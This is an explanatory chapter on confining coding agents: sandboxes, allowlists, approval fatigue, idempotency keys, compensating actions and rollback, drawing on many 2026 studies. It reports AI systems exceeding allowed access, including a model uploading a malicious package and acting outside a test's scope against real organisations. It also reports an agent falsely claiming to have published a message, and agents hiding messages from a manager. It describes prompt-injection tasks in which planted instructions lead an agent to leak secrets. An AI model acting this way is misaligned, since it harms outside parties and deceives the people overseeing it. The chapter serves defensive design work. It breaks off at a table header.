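Agents with internet access have caused real harm in security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The task was to break into computers, so the rate is a poor guide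 to how often agents that upgrade payment libraries would cause such harm.

A block on outside access can also fail. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes them to a configuration error that left the tests connected to the internet, although the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the batch that contained the fourth incident. Before the agent starts, a team can catch this kind of error by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the workspace.

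An allowlist controls where a request goes, but the harm may depend on what the request contains. Stripe, for example, receives test and real payments at the same address and distinguishes them only by the API key, so an allowlist that permits test payments also permits real ones.

Singh and Guda (2026) measured how much blocking the network hinders an agent and how risky it is to reopen it in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. They gave a coding agent small project tasks, some ordinary and some containing attacks. In the attack tasks, material that the agent read contained planted instructions, such as to disclose a secret or alter a protected file. The agent ran each task twice under each of five arrangements, first in a small set of tasks and then in a larger one.

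| Arrangement | Ordinary runs completed, small set | Ordinary runs completed, larger set | Attack runs with harm, small set | Attack runs with harm, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 |
| Rules that check each proposed action | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 |
| Network blocked, protected files read-only | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 |
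| Rules and blocks, with a mediator | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 |
| The same, with a check on contents | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 |

With the network blocked, every ordinary run that needed an upload failed and every other ordinary run succeeded. The drops to 6 of 8 and 12 of 24 therefore depend on how many upload tasks Singh and Guda included. Blocking the network might not affect task completion for a team whose agents only edit code, but it might make every task fail for a team whose agents publish reports.

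The mediator is a program outside the workspace that sends approved requests on the agent's behalf. With it, all the legitimate uploads worked again. But it approved requests by destination, so when a planted instruction led the agent to add a secret to an upload, the mediator delivered the secret too. Checking the contents of uploads stopped some but not all of these leaks.

In a smaller follow-up, the mediator accepted only a fixed public message, with or without a matching attestation. This stopped both attempted leaks but also rejected both legitimate uploads because of how the agent had written a line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent reported that it had published the message. A version that tolerated different formatting let both legitimate uploads through and still stopped both leaks. The approach works when the right text is known in advance, as in a standard status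 report, but hardly works for a reply to a customer.

These results come from one locally run model and from tasks that Singh and Guda wrote and had already explored. The zeros in the table don't show that an arrangement would withstand other attacks.

### Holding actions for approval

Some outside effects are the purpose of the task, such as an email telling customers about the new payment page. The team can have the harness put the agent's email in an outbox, where a person reads it and then sends or deletes it. This extends the keep-or-discard step to messages, as Sun and colleagues had hoped to do in 2005.

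Holding an action works badly when the agent needs its result. An agent that books a hotel can't continue without the confirmation number, and an agent that tests a payment has to know whether the provider accepted it. A held message can also go out of date. If the agent writes "your order ships tomorrow" on Friday and somebody approves it on Monday, the customer gets the wrong shipping date.

If Anthropic's estimate applied to the shop, holding only irreversible actions would interrupt the agent about once in 125 calls. But the harness has to recognise these actions before they happen. A rule that lists purchases, logins and destructive requests would miss a tip sent to the police. Holding everything that leaves the workspace is safer, but it also holds package downloads and test payments, so the reviewer gets many requests that don't matter.

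### When a confirmation gets lost

Even an approved action can go wrong if the agent performs it twice. Suppose the agent asks the payment provider to renew a subscription for $1,200. The provider charges the card, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, so it cannot tell whether the charge went through. If it tries again, the provider may charge the card a second time, and the customer pays $2,400.

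UndoBench tests this situation with simulated business services. Sah and colleagues ran every trial as a pair of runs with the same task, model, settings and random seed. Everything worked in one run, while in the other the service carried out a change but its confirmation never reached the agent. A run counted as a success only if it reached the goal without missing or duplicate effects. The main study used 12 tasks, 2 models, 2 agent frameworks, 3 recovery methods and 20 seeds, for 2,880 pairs.

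Without the fault, 2,406 runs succeeded, or 83.54 percent. Of the pairs containing those runs, 46.72 percent also succeeded with the fault. The second percentage leaves out pairs that failed without the fault, so comparing it directly with the first understates the drop. As a share of all pairs, success fell from 83.54 to 39.03 percent.

The simplest recovery method, naive retry, sends a failed call again up to three times, with growing pauses. It produced duplicate effects in 53.33 percent of its 960 trials. Both models in the main study were small and far from current standards: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Sah and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These are the results for naive retry:

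| | Small Llama models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without the fault | 83.5% | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Of those, also succeeded with it | 42.8% | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Trials with duplicate effects | 53.3% | 65.6% | 51.3% |

The commercial models recovered about half as often as the small ones, so old models alone do not explain the weak results. The timing of the fault mattered much more, because repeating a request is harmless if the first attempt had no effect. When the connection failed before the service had changed anything, the commercial models with naive retry recovered in 78.44 percent of the cases they could otherwise solve, compared with 21.48 percent when it failed afterwards.

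An idempotency key, a code that the agent's harness attaches to a request, removes the ambiguity on the server's side. The server stores the code with the result, and if the code arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. In the main study, keys raised recovery from 42.77 to 53.49 percent and lowered duplicates from 53.33 to 45.42 percent. The study had only 12 tasks, so the improvement in recovery and its size are both uncertain.

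The average is modest, but results differed sharply between services. Only 3 of the 12 supported the keys, and on those 3, every run that succeeded without the fault also succeeded with it. Subscription renewals went from 40 to 100 percent and wire transfers from 65 to 100 percent. Three other services had no duplicates for different reasons. For instance, a uniqueness rule prevented a database from running the same migration twice. On 5 of the remaining 6, retrying caused duplicates in every trial, with or without a key.

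Sah and colleagues then added support for keys to all 12 services and tested the commercial models again. Recovery rose from 33.20 percent with the original services to 97.24 percent, and no duplicates occurred. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model had returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool. This is the study's strongest result, but it required changing the services, which a team usually can't do when somebody else owns them.

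If a service doesn't support keys, the agent can check whether a request took effect before repeating it, for instance by asking the provider whether the charge exists. On four tasks with the commercial models, such checks raised recovery after a lost confirmation from 43.13 to 75 percent. They helped less when the service failed halfway through a change. Naive retry and keys never recovered from that, and checking first succeeded in 25.89 percent of cases, with all the successes in a single cloud task. In a Git task, the interrupted operation had left a lock file behind, and every new attempt failed until somebody removed it. Sah and colleagues added checking first after the main study, so its results are more tentative.

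A disposable workspace offers little help with a lost confirmation. UndoBench lists snapshots as a recovery method but leaves them out of its comparison, partly because nobody can snapshot a remote payment service. A local rollback can make matters worse, because an agent that returns to a snapshot from before a payment has no record of it in its files or memory and may pay again. A key calculated from the task and the contents of the request, as in UndoBench, would be the same after the rollback, so a server that supports keys would recognise the repeat. However, such keys also make two intentional payments of the same amount to the same person look like one.

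UndoBench shows that a good completion rate on a reliable network is a poor predictor of what happens when a reply is lost. It doesn't show how often agents cause duplicates in practice, because every faulted run contained exactly one fault, and real connections fail far less often than that. The services were also local imitations.

### Compensating actions

If an unwanted effect has already happened, the system can only compensate for it. Databases and business software have long used sagas, which divide a long job into smaller transactions and pair each one with an action that offsets it. If a transaction fails, the system runs the offsetting actions for the ones already completed.

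Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply this to agents. In one of their examples, an agent books a flight and a hotel, and then the car booking fails. RAC sits between the agent and its tools and handles the failure as follows:

1. It has already recorded every tool call in a log, including the confirmation number for the flight.
2. It repeats the car booking if the error looks temporary.
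3. If that fails, it asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
4. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log, undoing later steps before the ones they depended on. It looks up the matching action for each tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and fills in the recorded confirmation number.
5. It adds a summary of the cancellations to the agent's context, so that the agent doesn't go on to charge for a trip that no longer exists.

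The developer doesn't have to predict the order of the steps, which matters because an agent chooses them as it goes. Perera and colleagues report that, on complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both running time and token use (the amount of text a model processes) than recovery methods that rely on a language model. Three of the team's four members work at the software company WSO2. The figures measure the efficiency of recovery and don't show how many unwanted effects remained.

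Step 2 has the same weakness as naive retry in UndoBench. If the car company made the booking but its confirmation got lost, RAC may book a second car. Step 4 cancels completed actions, so it may never cancel a booking logged as failed.

Compensation also requires knowing which action undoes each tool's effects. Tool developers can state that action in the tool's description, or the team can supply it. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to look for one. If the model finds none, RAC treats the tool as having no side effects, a simplification that Perera and colleagues acknowledge. This is reasonable for a tool that looks up flight times, but a tool that sends email has no such action either, because nobody can unsend an email. RAC would therefore treat one of the few irreversible actions as harmless. In the web shop, it could refund the $80 but do nothing about the receipt that the agent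 had emailed to the customer.

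## How much freedom to give the agent inside

The web shop's two agents now have their own containers, file layers, database clones and test keys. The team still has to decide when an agent must stop and ask before it acts. There are three basic regimes:

- **Approval for each command.** The harness shows the user every command that could change something and waits for an answer.
- **Free action inside a boundary.** The agent runs anything that its confinement permits without asking, and asks only when it needs to go further.
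- **Unrestricted action.** Every command runs at once, with all the rights of the user who started the agent. Claude Code has a bypass mode for this, and many developers call it "YOLO mode".

All three work with or without a copy, but a wrong decision does less damage in a copy. If an agent deletes a table in its database clone, the team can make a new clone. If a person has to approve that deletion, they have less attention left for the requests that matter.

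### Approval fatigue

Approval protects the original only if the user reads the request. Users pay less attention after answering many requests, most of them harmless, which is called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

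A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands deserve approval. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they read some of what they're shown, but people also have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a command.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, though the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database, and Anthropic sells the automatic alternative it compared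 them with. Still, the testers missed about six in seven of the dangerous commands, so permission requests are a weak safeguard even if real developers do somewhat better.

Many users avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover any command that starts with `python` or `node`, which is nearly the same as allowing every command, because a script can do whatever the user can.

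Vague approval requests make careful review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do to their files. Because the study only covers reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval causes it.

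In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than the others, so warnings alone probably won't prevent this. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

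*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval can reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust. It recommends that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action. For the web shop, a request to delete the payments table in a clone would then look different from a request to delete it in the live database, although the command is identical. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A disposable workspace makes changes to the copied state reversible, and confinement bounds the agent.

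### Confinement in Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code's sandboxed command line can write only inside the project folder, and its network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox that permits only approved addresses. The operating system enforces both limits, which also apply to any script or program that a command starts. If a command tries to exceed these limits, the user gets a permission request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84 percent in the company's internal use.

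Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, works similarly. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) describes separate versions for macOS and Linux; the Linux version also runs inside Windows. On macOS, the rules also block writes to Git's hooks and configuration file, even though these are inside the project folder. This prevents the hidden hook changes that Docker warned about. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than its unsandboxed agents, and when they do stop, it is usually to ask for internet access.

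Both figures come from the companies that sell the products and aren't comparable with each other. If Claude Code used to ask about nearly everything and Cursor's users had already approved many commands in advance, the same sandbox would produce a larger percentage drop in Claude Code. Neither company says how many sessions it compared or whether they involved similar work.

The figures are also more about confinement than copying, since in both products the agent can still edit the original project folder. They measure interruptions rather than completed tasks. Any effect on completion should be largest when an agent runs overnight and nobody is there to answer it.

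Letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox also depends on the sandbox being set up correctly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives this as its main reservation about automatic approval in sandboxes, and the security tests that were supposed to be offline but had internet access are an example of such a mistake. If the sandbox doesn't isolate the agent, a user who has stopped reading approval requests because they trust it is worse off than before.

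### Programs that review actions

Maintaining a sandbox takes work, because somebody has to configure each new tool or address. Anthropic and Cursor therefore also offer a middle way, in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Anthropic describes the process:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review, because the user can inspect those edits through version control.
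2. A classifier (here, a model that answers "allow" or "block") checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. It gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

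The argument in step 1 doesn't hold for the web shop's settings file, which isn't in Git. If the agent overwrites that file in the original folder, Git can't show the edit or restore the old version. If the agent worked in a disposable copy, the original file would survive.

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. In the later experiment with paid testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

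Cursor's version also interrupts rarely. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. Allowlists and the sandbox handle many commands without the classifier.

Anthropic says that among business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). This is the closest thing to an output figure, but it is poor evidence that fewer interruptions lead to more finished work. The customers chose the mode themselves, and people who hand more work to agents probably both submit more changes and prefer fewer interruptions. A pull request may also be small, wrong or never merged.

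A classifier and a boundary fail in different ways. If somebody leaves the live database password in the shop's settings file and the network rules allow the connection, the boundary lets a destructive migration through, while a classifier may recognise the danger. But the classifier will sometimes be wrong, whereas keeping the password out of the workspace blocks the migration every time.

### What restrictions cost: Boundary-Bench

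A boundary reduces interruptions, but it can also block something the task needs. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built Boundary-Bench to measure this cost. It uses the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs such as compiling a program or repairing a Git project, each with its own verifier. The agents attempted them at three levels of restriction:

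- **No restrictions.** The agent works as root, the Linux administrator account, with full internet access and permission to write anywhere.
- **Ordinary user.** The agent loses its administrator rights. The researchers add no other limits on files and leave internet access open.
- **Strictest level.** The agent also can't write to system folders or most of its home folder, and can reach only a fixed list of 205 domains that developers commonly need, plus the model provider's own address. The researchers based this level on security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency.

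The study tested 12 combinations of model and harness, with three trials per task at each level, for a total of 9,612 trials. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. A blocked action produced an ordinary error, such as a refused web request or a message that a folder was read-only.

Every pair completed fewer tasks under the strictest level and cost more to run:

| Model and harness | Completed, no restrictions | Completed, strictest level | Points lost | Increase in cost |
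|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | 9.7 | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 67.8% | 11.2 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 63.3% | 11.6 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | 12.3 | 35% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 44.2% | 15.4 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 63.3% | 15.7 | 23% |
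| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 40.4% | 16.5 | 34% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 54.7% | 17.6 | 47% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | 17.6 | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | 18.3 | 21% |

Each task had only three trials, so small differences between pairs of model and harness mean little. The results also depend on both the model and the harness. GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate without restrictions fell from 71.9 percent in Codex to 34.5 percent in Grok Build, a much larger drop than any restriction caused.

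#### The audit

These losses include both tasks that became harder and tasks that became impossible. To separate them, Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's reference solution, the worked answer that comes with the benchmark, under the strictest level. It still worked for 50 tasks. It failed for another 32, but the researchers wrote different solutions that obeyed the restrictions. The remaining 7 tasks were impossible. Six required writing to a system folder that was now read-only, and the seventh required a file from a website that wasn't on the list.

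Thirteen trials of that seventh task, which was to count the tokens in a dataset, passed anyway. The researchers describe one restricted trial in which the agent never obtained the dataset but submitted the exact count. It may have memorised the answer, though the record can't prove it.

The audit also found five verifiers that were too narrow. One task asked for a working copy of the database program SQLite. Agents built it correctly in their own folder, but the verifier searched only the administrator's usual locations and failed every restricted trial. After the researchers broadened the check, 80.6 percent of those trials passed, compared with 97.2 percent of unrestricted trials. Of the other four repairs, only one changed any results.

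The impossible tasks also account for most of Grok 4.5's cost increase. One pass through these seven tasks cost about $48 at the strictest level, compared with $1.28 without restrictions. On the other 82 tasks, its cost rose by 68 percent, which is still the largest increase but far less than 167 percent.

#### Where the loss came from

With the impossible tasks removed and the verifiers repaired, the average completion rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent:

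| Outcome on the 82 possible tasks | No restrictions | Ordinary user | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Losing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points. The network and file limits, which the researchers didn't test separately, account for the other 1.8.

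Nearly all of the loss came from the 32 tasks whose reference solution stopped working under the restrictions. Their completion rate dropped from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked, the rate went from 73.8 to 71.8 percent, a change small enough to be noise. The two groups were about equally hard without restrictions, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. This is probably the study's most useful result for a team, because anyone can check whether a known solution still works under the restrictions before paying for any agent runs.

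Blocked agents rarely gave up and often kept building workarounds until time ran out. In one task, agents had to install a statistics package for the programming language R, but the usual download site was blocked. They tried one mirror after another until they found the package on an allowed Ubuntu server. Their calculations were correct in nearly every trial, but the verifier failed them all because it opened a new session, and each agent had installed the package where only its own script could find it.

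The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions. With them, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The agent still succeeded in compiling a verified C compiler 84 percent of the time, but its success rate at training an image classifier fell from 90 to 29 percent. The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and traced the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of programming tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

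Agents also kept making requests after the network limit blocked them. Trials that hit the limit averaged 10.5 blocked requests, and one had 171. Some of these were automatic, since package installers retry failed downloads.

Memory limits can have a similar effect, even if nobody thinks of them as permissions. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model and harness under six resource settings, and the success rate rose as the limits loosened. If a container has no spare memory, a brief spike in use can kill a program that would otherwise have finished.

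#### What the comparison can't show

Every Boundary-Bench trial ran in a fresh cloud sandbox, including the trials without restrictions. The study therefore measures how much restrictions hinder agents inside disposable workspaces. It can't show whether an agent completes more tasks in a copy than in the original, because no agent worked on an original. It also doesn't compare human approval with automatic action, since no person approved anything, or test whether the restrictions would stop an attack.

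The study does suggest one indirect way disposability could help. Few people would give an agent administrator rights on their own computer, but those rights are much less dangerous inside a virtual machine that will be deleted an hour later. By the study's estimate, they would add about 5.6 points over an ordinary account on the possible tasks and make six of the seven impossible ones possible again. A team whose agents only edit code and run tests may gain nothing, because its tasks resemble the 50 that hardly changed. Nobody seems to have directly compared restricted agents working on an original with unrestricted agents working on a copy.

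### Telling the agent about its workspace

The agents in Boundary-Bench had to infer the restrictions from error messages, which may have made the losses larger than necessary. Agents in Cursor's first sandbox tests had a similar problem and repeated the same blocked command without asking for more permissions. Betts and colleagues then changed the command output to name the restriction that had caused the failure and, in some cases, to recommend asking for permission. They report that agents recovered much better and that scores on Cursor's internal benchmark improved significantly, but give no figures.

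General reminders to be careful may do less than specific information. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), researchers removed the wording that told an agent to use no more access than the task required. For the model without special training, the rate of safe success (completing the task without excess access) barely changed, falling from 61.65 to 60.92 percent.

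No published experiment appears to vary only whether an agent is told that its workspace is disposable. The existing studies change something else at the same time or measure something other than task completion. For instance, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gave some agents a rollback tool and instructions saying that rolling back usually takes less work than repairing a bad attempt. The other agents got neither the tool nor the instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being able to undo actions from the effect of knowing they can be undone.

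*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of an agent's situation, across 23 models and more than 600,000 samples, to measure their effect on unsanctioned behaviour such as hiding a message from a manager. Whether the agent was told to act independently or to consult people had one of the larger effects. Disposability wasn't among the 12 features, but the result matters for anyone who tests it. A prompt such as "this is only a copy, so work on your own" also tells the agent to act independently, which is already known to affect behaviour.

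Other experiments vary whether the agent is told that its situation is real. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents and found that this framing strongly influenced how often they took harmful actions in ordinary scenarios. The study didn't measure whether the framing affected task completion.

The most detailed evidence comes from one of the security tests that Anthropic had wrongly connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later restarted the model from different points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. In runs restarted just before the model committed to the upload, signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it acknowledged that this might be so from about 11 to 88 percent, but the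 share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at roughly 45 percent.

Only an explicit statement worked. When a line in the output identified the server as a live host on the public internet, the model never continued with the upload by the original route, though in 22 percent of runs it searched for a simulated way to do it. Reminders also became less effective as the conversation continued. A message that limited the task to the named systems stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came last in the text, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. These results concern harmful actions by one model in a hacking exercise, with the usual safeguards off and a record that already contained some bad decisions, so they are weak evidence about ordinary programming.

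Telling the shop's agent that it works on a copy could help, because it might run a risky migration instead of working around it, and learn from the result. It could also make the agent careless with things that aren't copies. Until somebody tests this, it is sensible to tell the agent explicitly that the code and database are copies, the payment account is a test account, and any other service is real.

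### A rule for choosing permissions

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) requires more than an undo command before letting an agent take an action. Somebody must have the earlier state and the authority to restore it, must have verified that restoring works, and must protect any work done since. The agent must also be unable to cause irreversible effects elsewhere. A disposable workspace meets most of these conditions for whatever it covers, because the original is the earlier state and doesn't need to be restored.

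Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't reduce interruptions by itself. In recorded runs, a permission system interrupted harmless actions slightly more often once it took reversibility into account. Interruptions fall when the team moves more of the task into copies, because fewer actions then need a decision.

The agent should act without asking when an action can change only things the team is willing to delete. If an action can change anything else and the task doesn't require it, the team should make that action impossible, preferably by withholding the password or network route it needs. A person should have to approve only those actions that the task requires and that can change something the team isn't willing to delete.

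For the web shop, the rule gives these permissions:

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code, install packages, restart the test server | Free | The changes stay in the agent's layer and container |
| Rewrite or delete tables in the database clone | Free | The team can make another clone |
| Install system programs as administrator | Free inside the container | Deleting the container removes them |
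| Make test payments | Free, with a test key | No money moves |
| Contact an address that isn't on the list | Blocked, with an error that names the rule | The request could leak data or change something outside |
| Use the live database or live payment key | Impossible, because the agent has neither | A mistake would reach customers |
| Email customers about the new payment page | A person approves each message | The task needs it and nobody can recall it |

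The third row needs some care because administrator rights are riskier on a shared kernel. If the team doesn't trust the packages its agents install, it should use a virtual machine for this task instead.

Before starting the agents, the team should run its own version of the Boundary-Bench audit. A developer opens the workspace, installs the current packages, builds the shop, runs the tests and makes one test payment. If the installation fails because it downloads a file from an unlisted address, the developer can add the address to the list or put the file in the container image. Otherwise each agent may spend an hour rebuilding the package from source, and the team will pay for each agent's time.

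If the team can't make a copy, it has to rely on human approval. Suppose the shop's database service offers no clones and last night's backup is unusable. The agent can still write the migration script and test it on a small invented table, but a person should read the script and run it on the live database. The person is much more likely to read a single request about an important command than the fiftieth request of the afternoon.

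## Undoing mistakes during a task

An agent with sensible permissions can still damage its own copy. Suppose the web shop's agent has edited 30 files for the payment upgrade and then drops a column of old transaction numbers that the refund code turns out to need.

Rolling back to a snapshot from just before the agent dropped the column would restore the column and keep the earlier edits. A rollback involves three decisions: when to stop, which snapshot to restore, and what the agent should remember about the abandoned attempt.

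### When to stop

Agents usually go wrong well before anybody can see it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line agents on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. In the median run, the error that, in hindsight, determined the failure came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without an error message at step 2. The agent built a website in the wrong place and found out only at step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

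Zhao and colleagues also marked the point after which a failed run never recovered. The median gap between the decisive error and this point was one step, so agents that can only move forward have little time to correct themselves. An agent with snapshots may have longer, because it can return to step 6 even if it notices the problem at step 16. They didn't test that.

Catching errors early is difficult even for a separate monitor. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs and asked whether each run was already beyond recovery. When it flagged a run as lost, it was right 82 percent of the time, but it caught at most 28.8 percent of the lost runs and flagged fewer than 9 percent of failures before they became final.

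Stopping at every error would be a mistake too, since 71 percent of the successful runs recovered from at least one. The length of a repair may be a better signal of when to roll back. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, so a harness could suggest a rollback when a repair runs long. The right threshold will vary, because these figures come from 2025 models that completed only about a third of the tasks.

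### Which snapshot to restore

Restoring the newest snapshot may not undo a mistake, because that snapshot may already contain it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved version of a document as snapshot A, then saves an experimental edit as snapshot B, which fails a required check. If a later tool call fails, restoring B brings back the rejected edit. The agent should return to A, provided the approval still applies.

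Zhang and Liu also point out that an agent can choose a bad snapshot and still complete the task. If the agent restores B and happens to repair it, the final document passes. A completion rate therefore doesn't measure how well a system chooses its snapshots.

Going back to the beginning removes the mistake but also all the good work. The agent should usually restore the latest snapshot from before the cause of the problem, which for the web shop is the one from just before the agent dropped the column. Choosing a snapshot is harder when the cause is unclear.

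A suitable snapshot also has to exist. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves one before each user prompt. If the user asked for the whole payment upgrade in one prompt, the only snapshot is from before all 30 edits. The research systems below save a state at every step, which is practical if the copying method is fast enough.

### What the agent should remember

An agent works from its conversation, which contains its instructions, its own replies and the tool results so far. Undoing a mistake requires returning the files and the conversation to the same point. Restoring only the files leaves the conversation describing edits that no longer exist, while restoring only the conversation leaves the agent with file changes it has no record of making.

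Claude Code's rewind menu lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both. Anthropic notes that the file-rewind function in its toolkit for building agents restores files but leaves the conversation intact. A developer who uses it has to handle the mismatch between the two separately.

Old mistakes in a conversation can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as words came up. The researchers then made a chosen share of the totals in the earlier conversation wrong. The more errors the conversation contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but largely not with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For agents built on reasoning models, the mismatch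 between the conversation and the files is probably the more important reason to rewind the conversation.

If a rollback restores both the files and the text the agent was working from, the agent may well make the same choice again. It needs a note about what went wrong, and the note has to leave out anything the rollback has made false. For example, the note can include the fact that the refund code needs the old transaction numbers, but it should leave out that the new table is ready, because the rollback has undone that work.

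### AgentRewind

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that leaves all three decisions to the agent. It works as follows:

1. At every call to the model, AgentRewind records the conversation and saves the workspace's files in a separate Git repository outside the workspace.
2. An agent that thinks it is stuck calls a tool that lists up to 80 earlier snapshots, with a summary of what happened after each.
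3. The agent picks one and writes a note about what it tried and learned.
4. AgentRewind stops the agent's process, starts a new one, and restores the files and the conversation to the chosen point. It takes the earlier replies and tool results from its log, so no command runs a second time.
5. It adds this note and any earlier ones to the conversation, and the agent continues from there.

#### The tasks

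The team also built a benchmark, MettleBench, by rewriting tasks from five existing ones. Each of its 82 tasks is one engineering job with 5 to 12 requirements, all of which must be met at the end. In one task, the agent has to recover colleagues' deleted work from a Git repository and also remove every leaked password from its history. If it cleans the history first, it permanently destroys the deleted work.

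When the agent submits its work, the verifier describes the first unmet requirement, and the agent can try again. A run ends when the work meets every requirement or when five submissions in a row fail on the same one.

These tasks suit a rollback system because they involve many ordinary operations that the tools can't reverse, such as dropping a database column. Zhuang and colleagues say they added no artificial traps, and every task can be solved without undoing anything. But the same team designed both the method and the test, so the results on the independent Terminal-Bench 2.0 are a useful check.

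#### The results

The researchers compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. In the first, the agent continues from its current files and conversation after a failed submission. The second, restarting with notes, resets both and gives the agent a record of its earlier failures. In the third, the agent continues, but a small safety model reviews every action before it runs.

| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
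|---|---|---|---|
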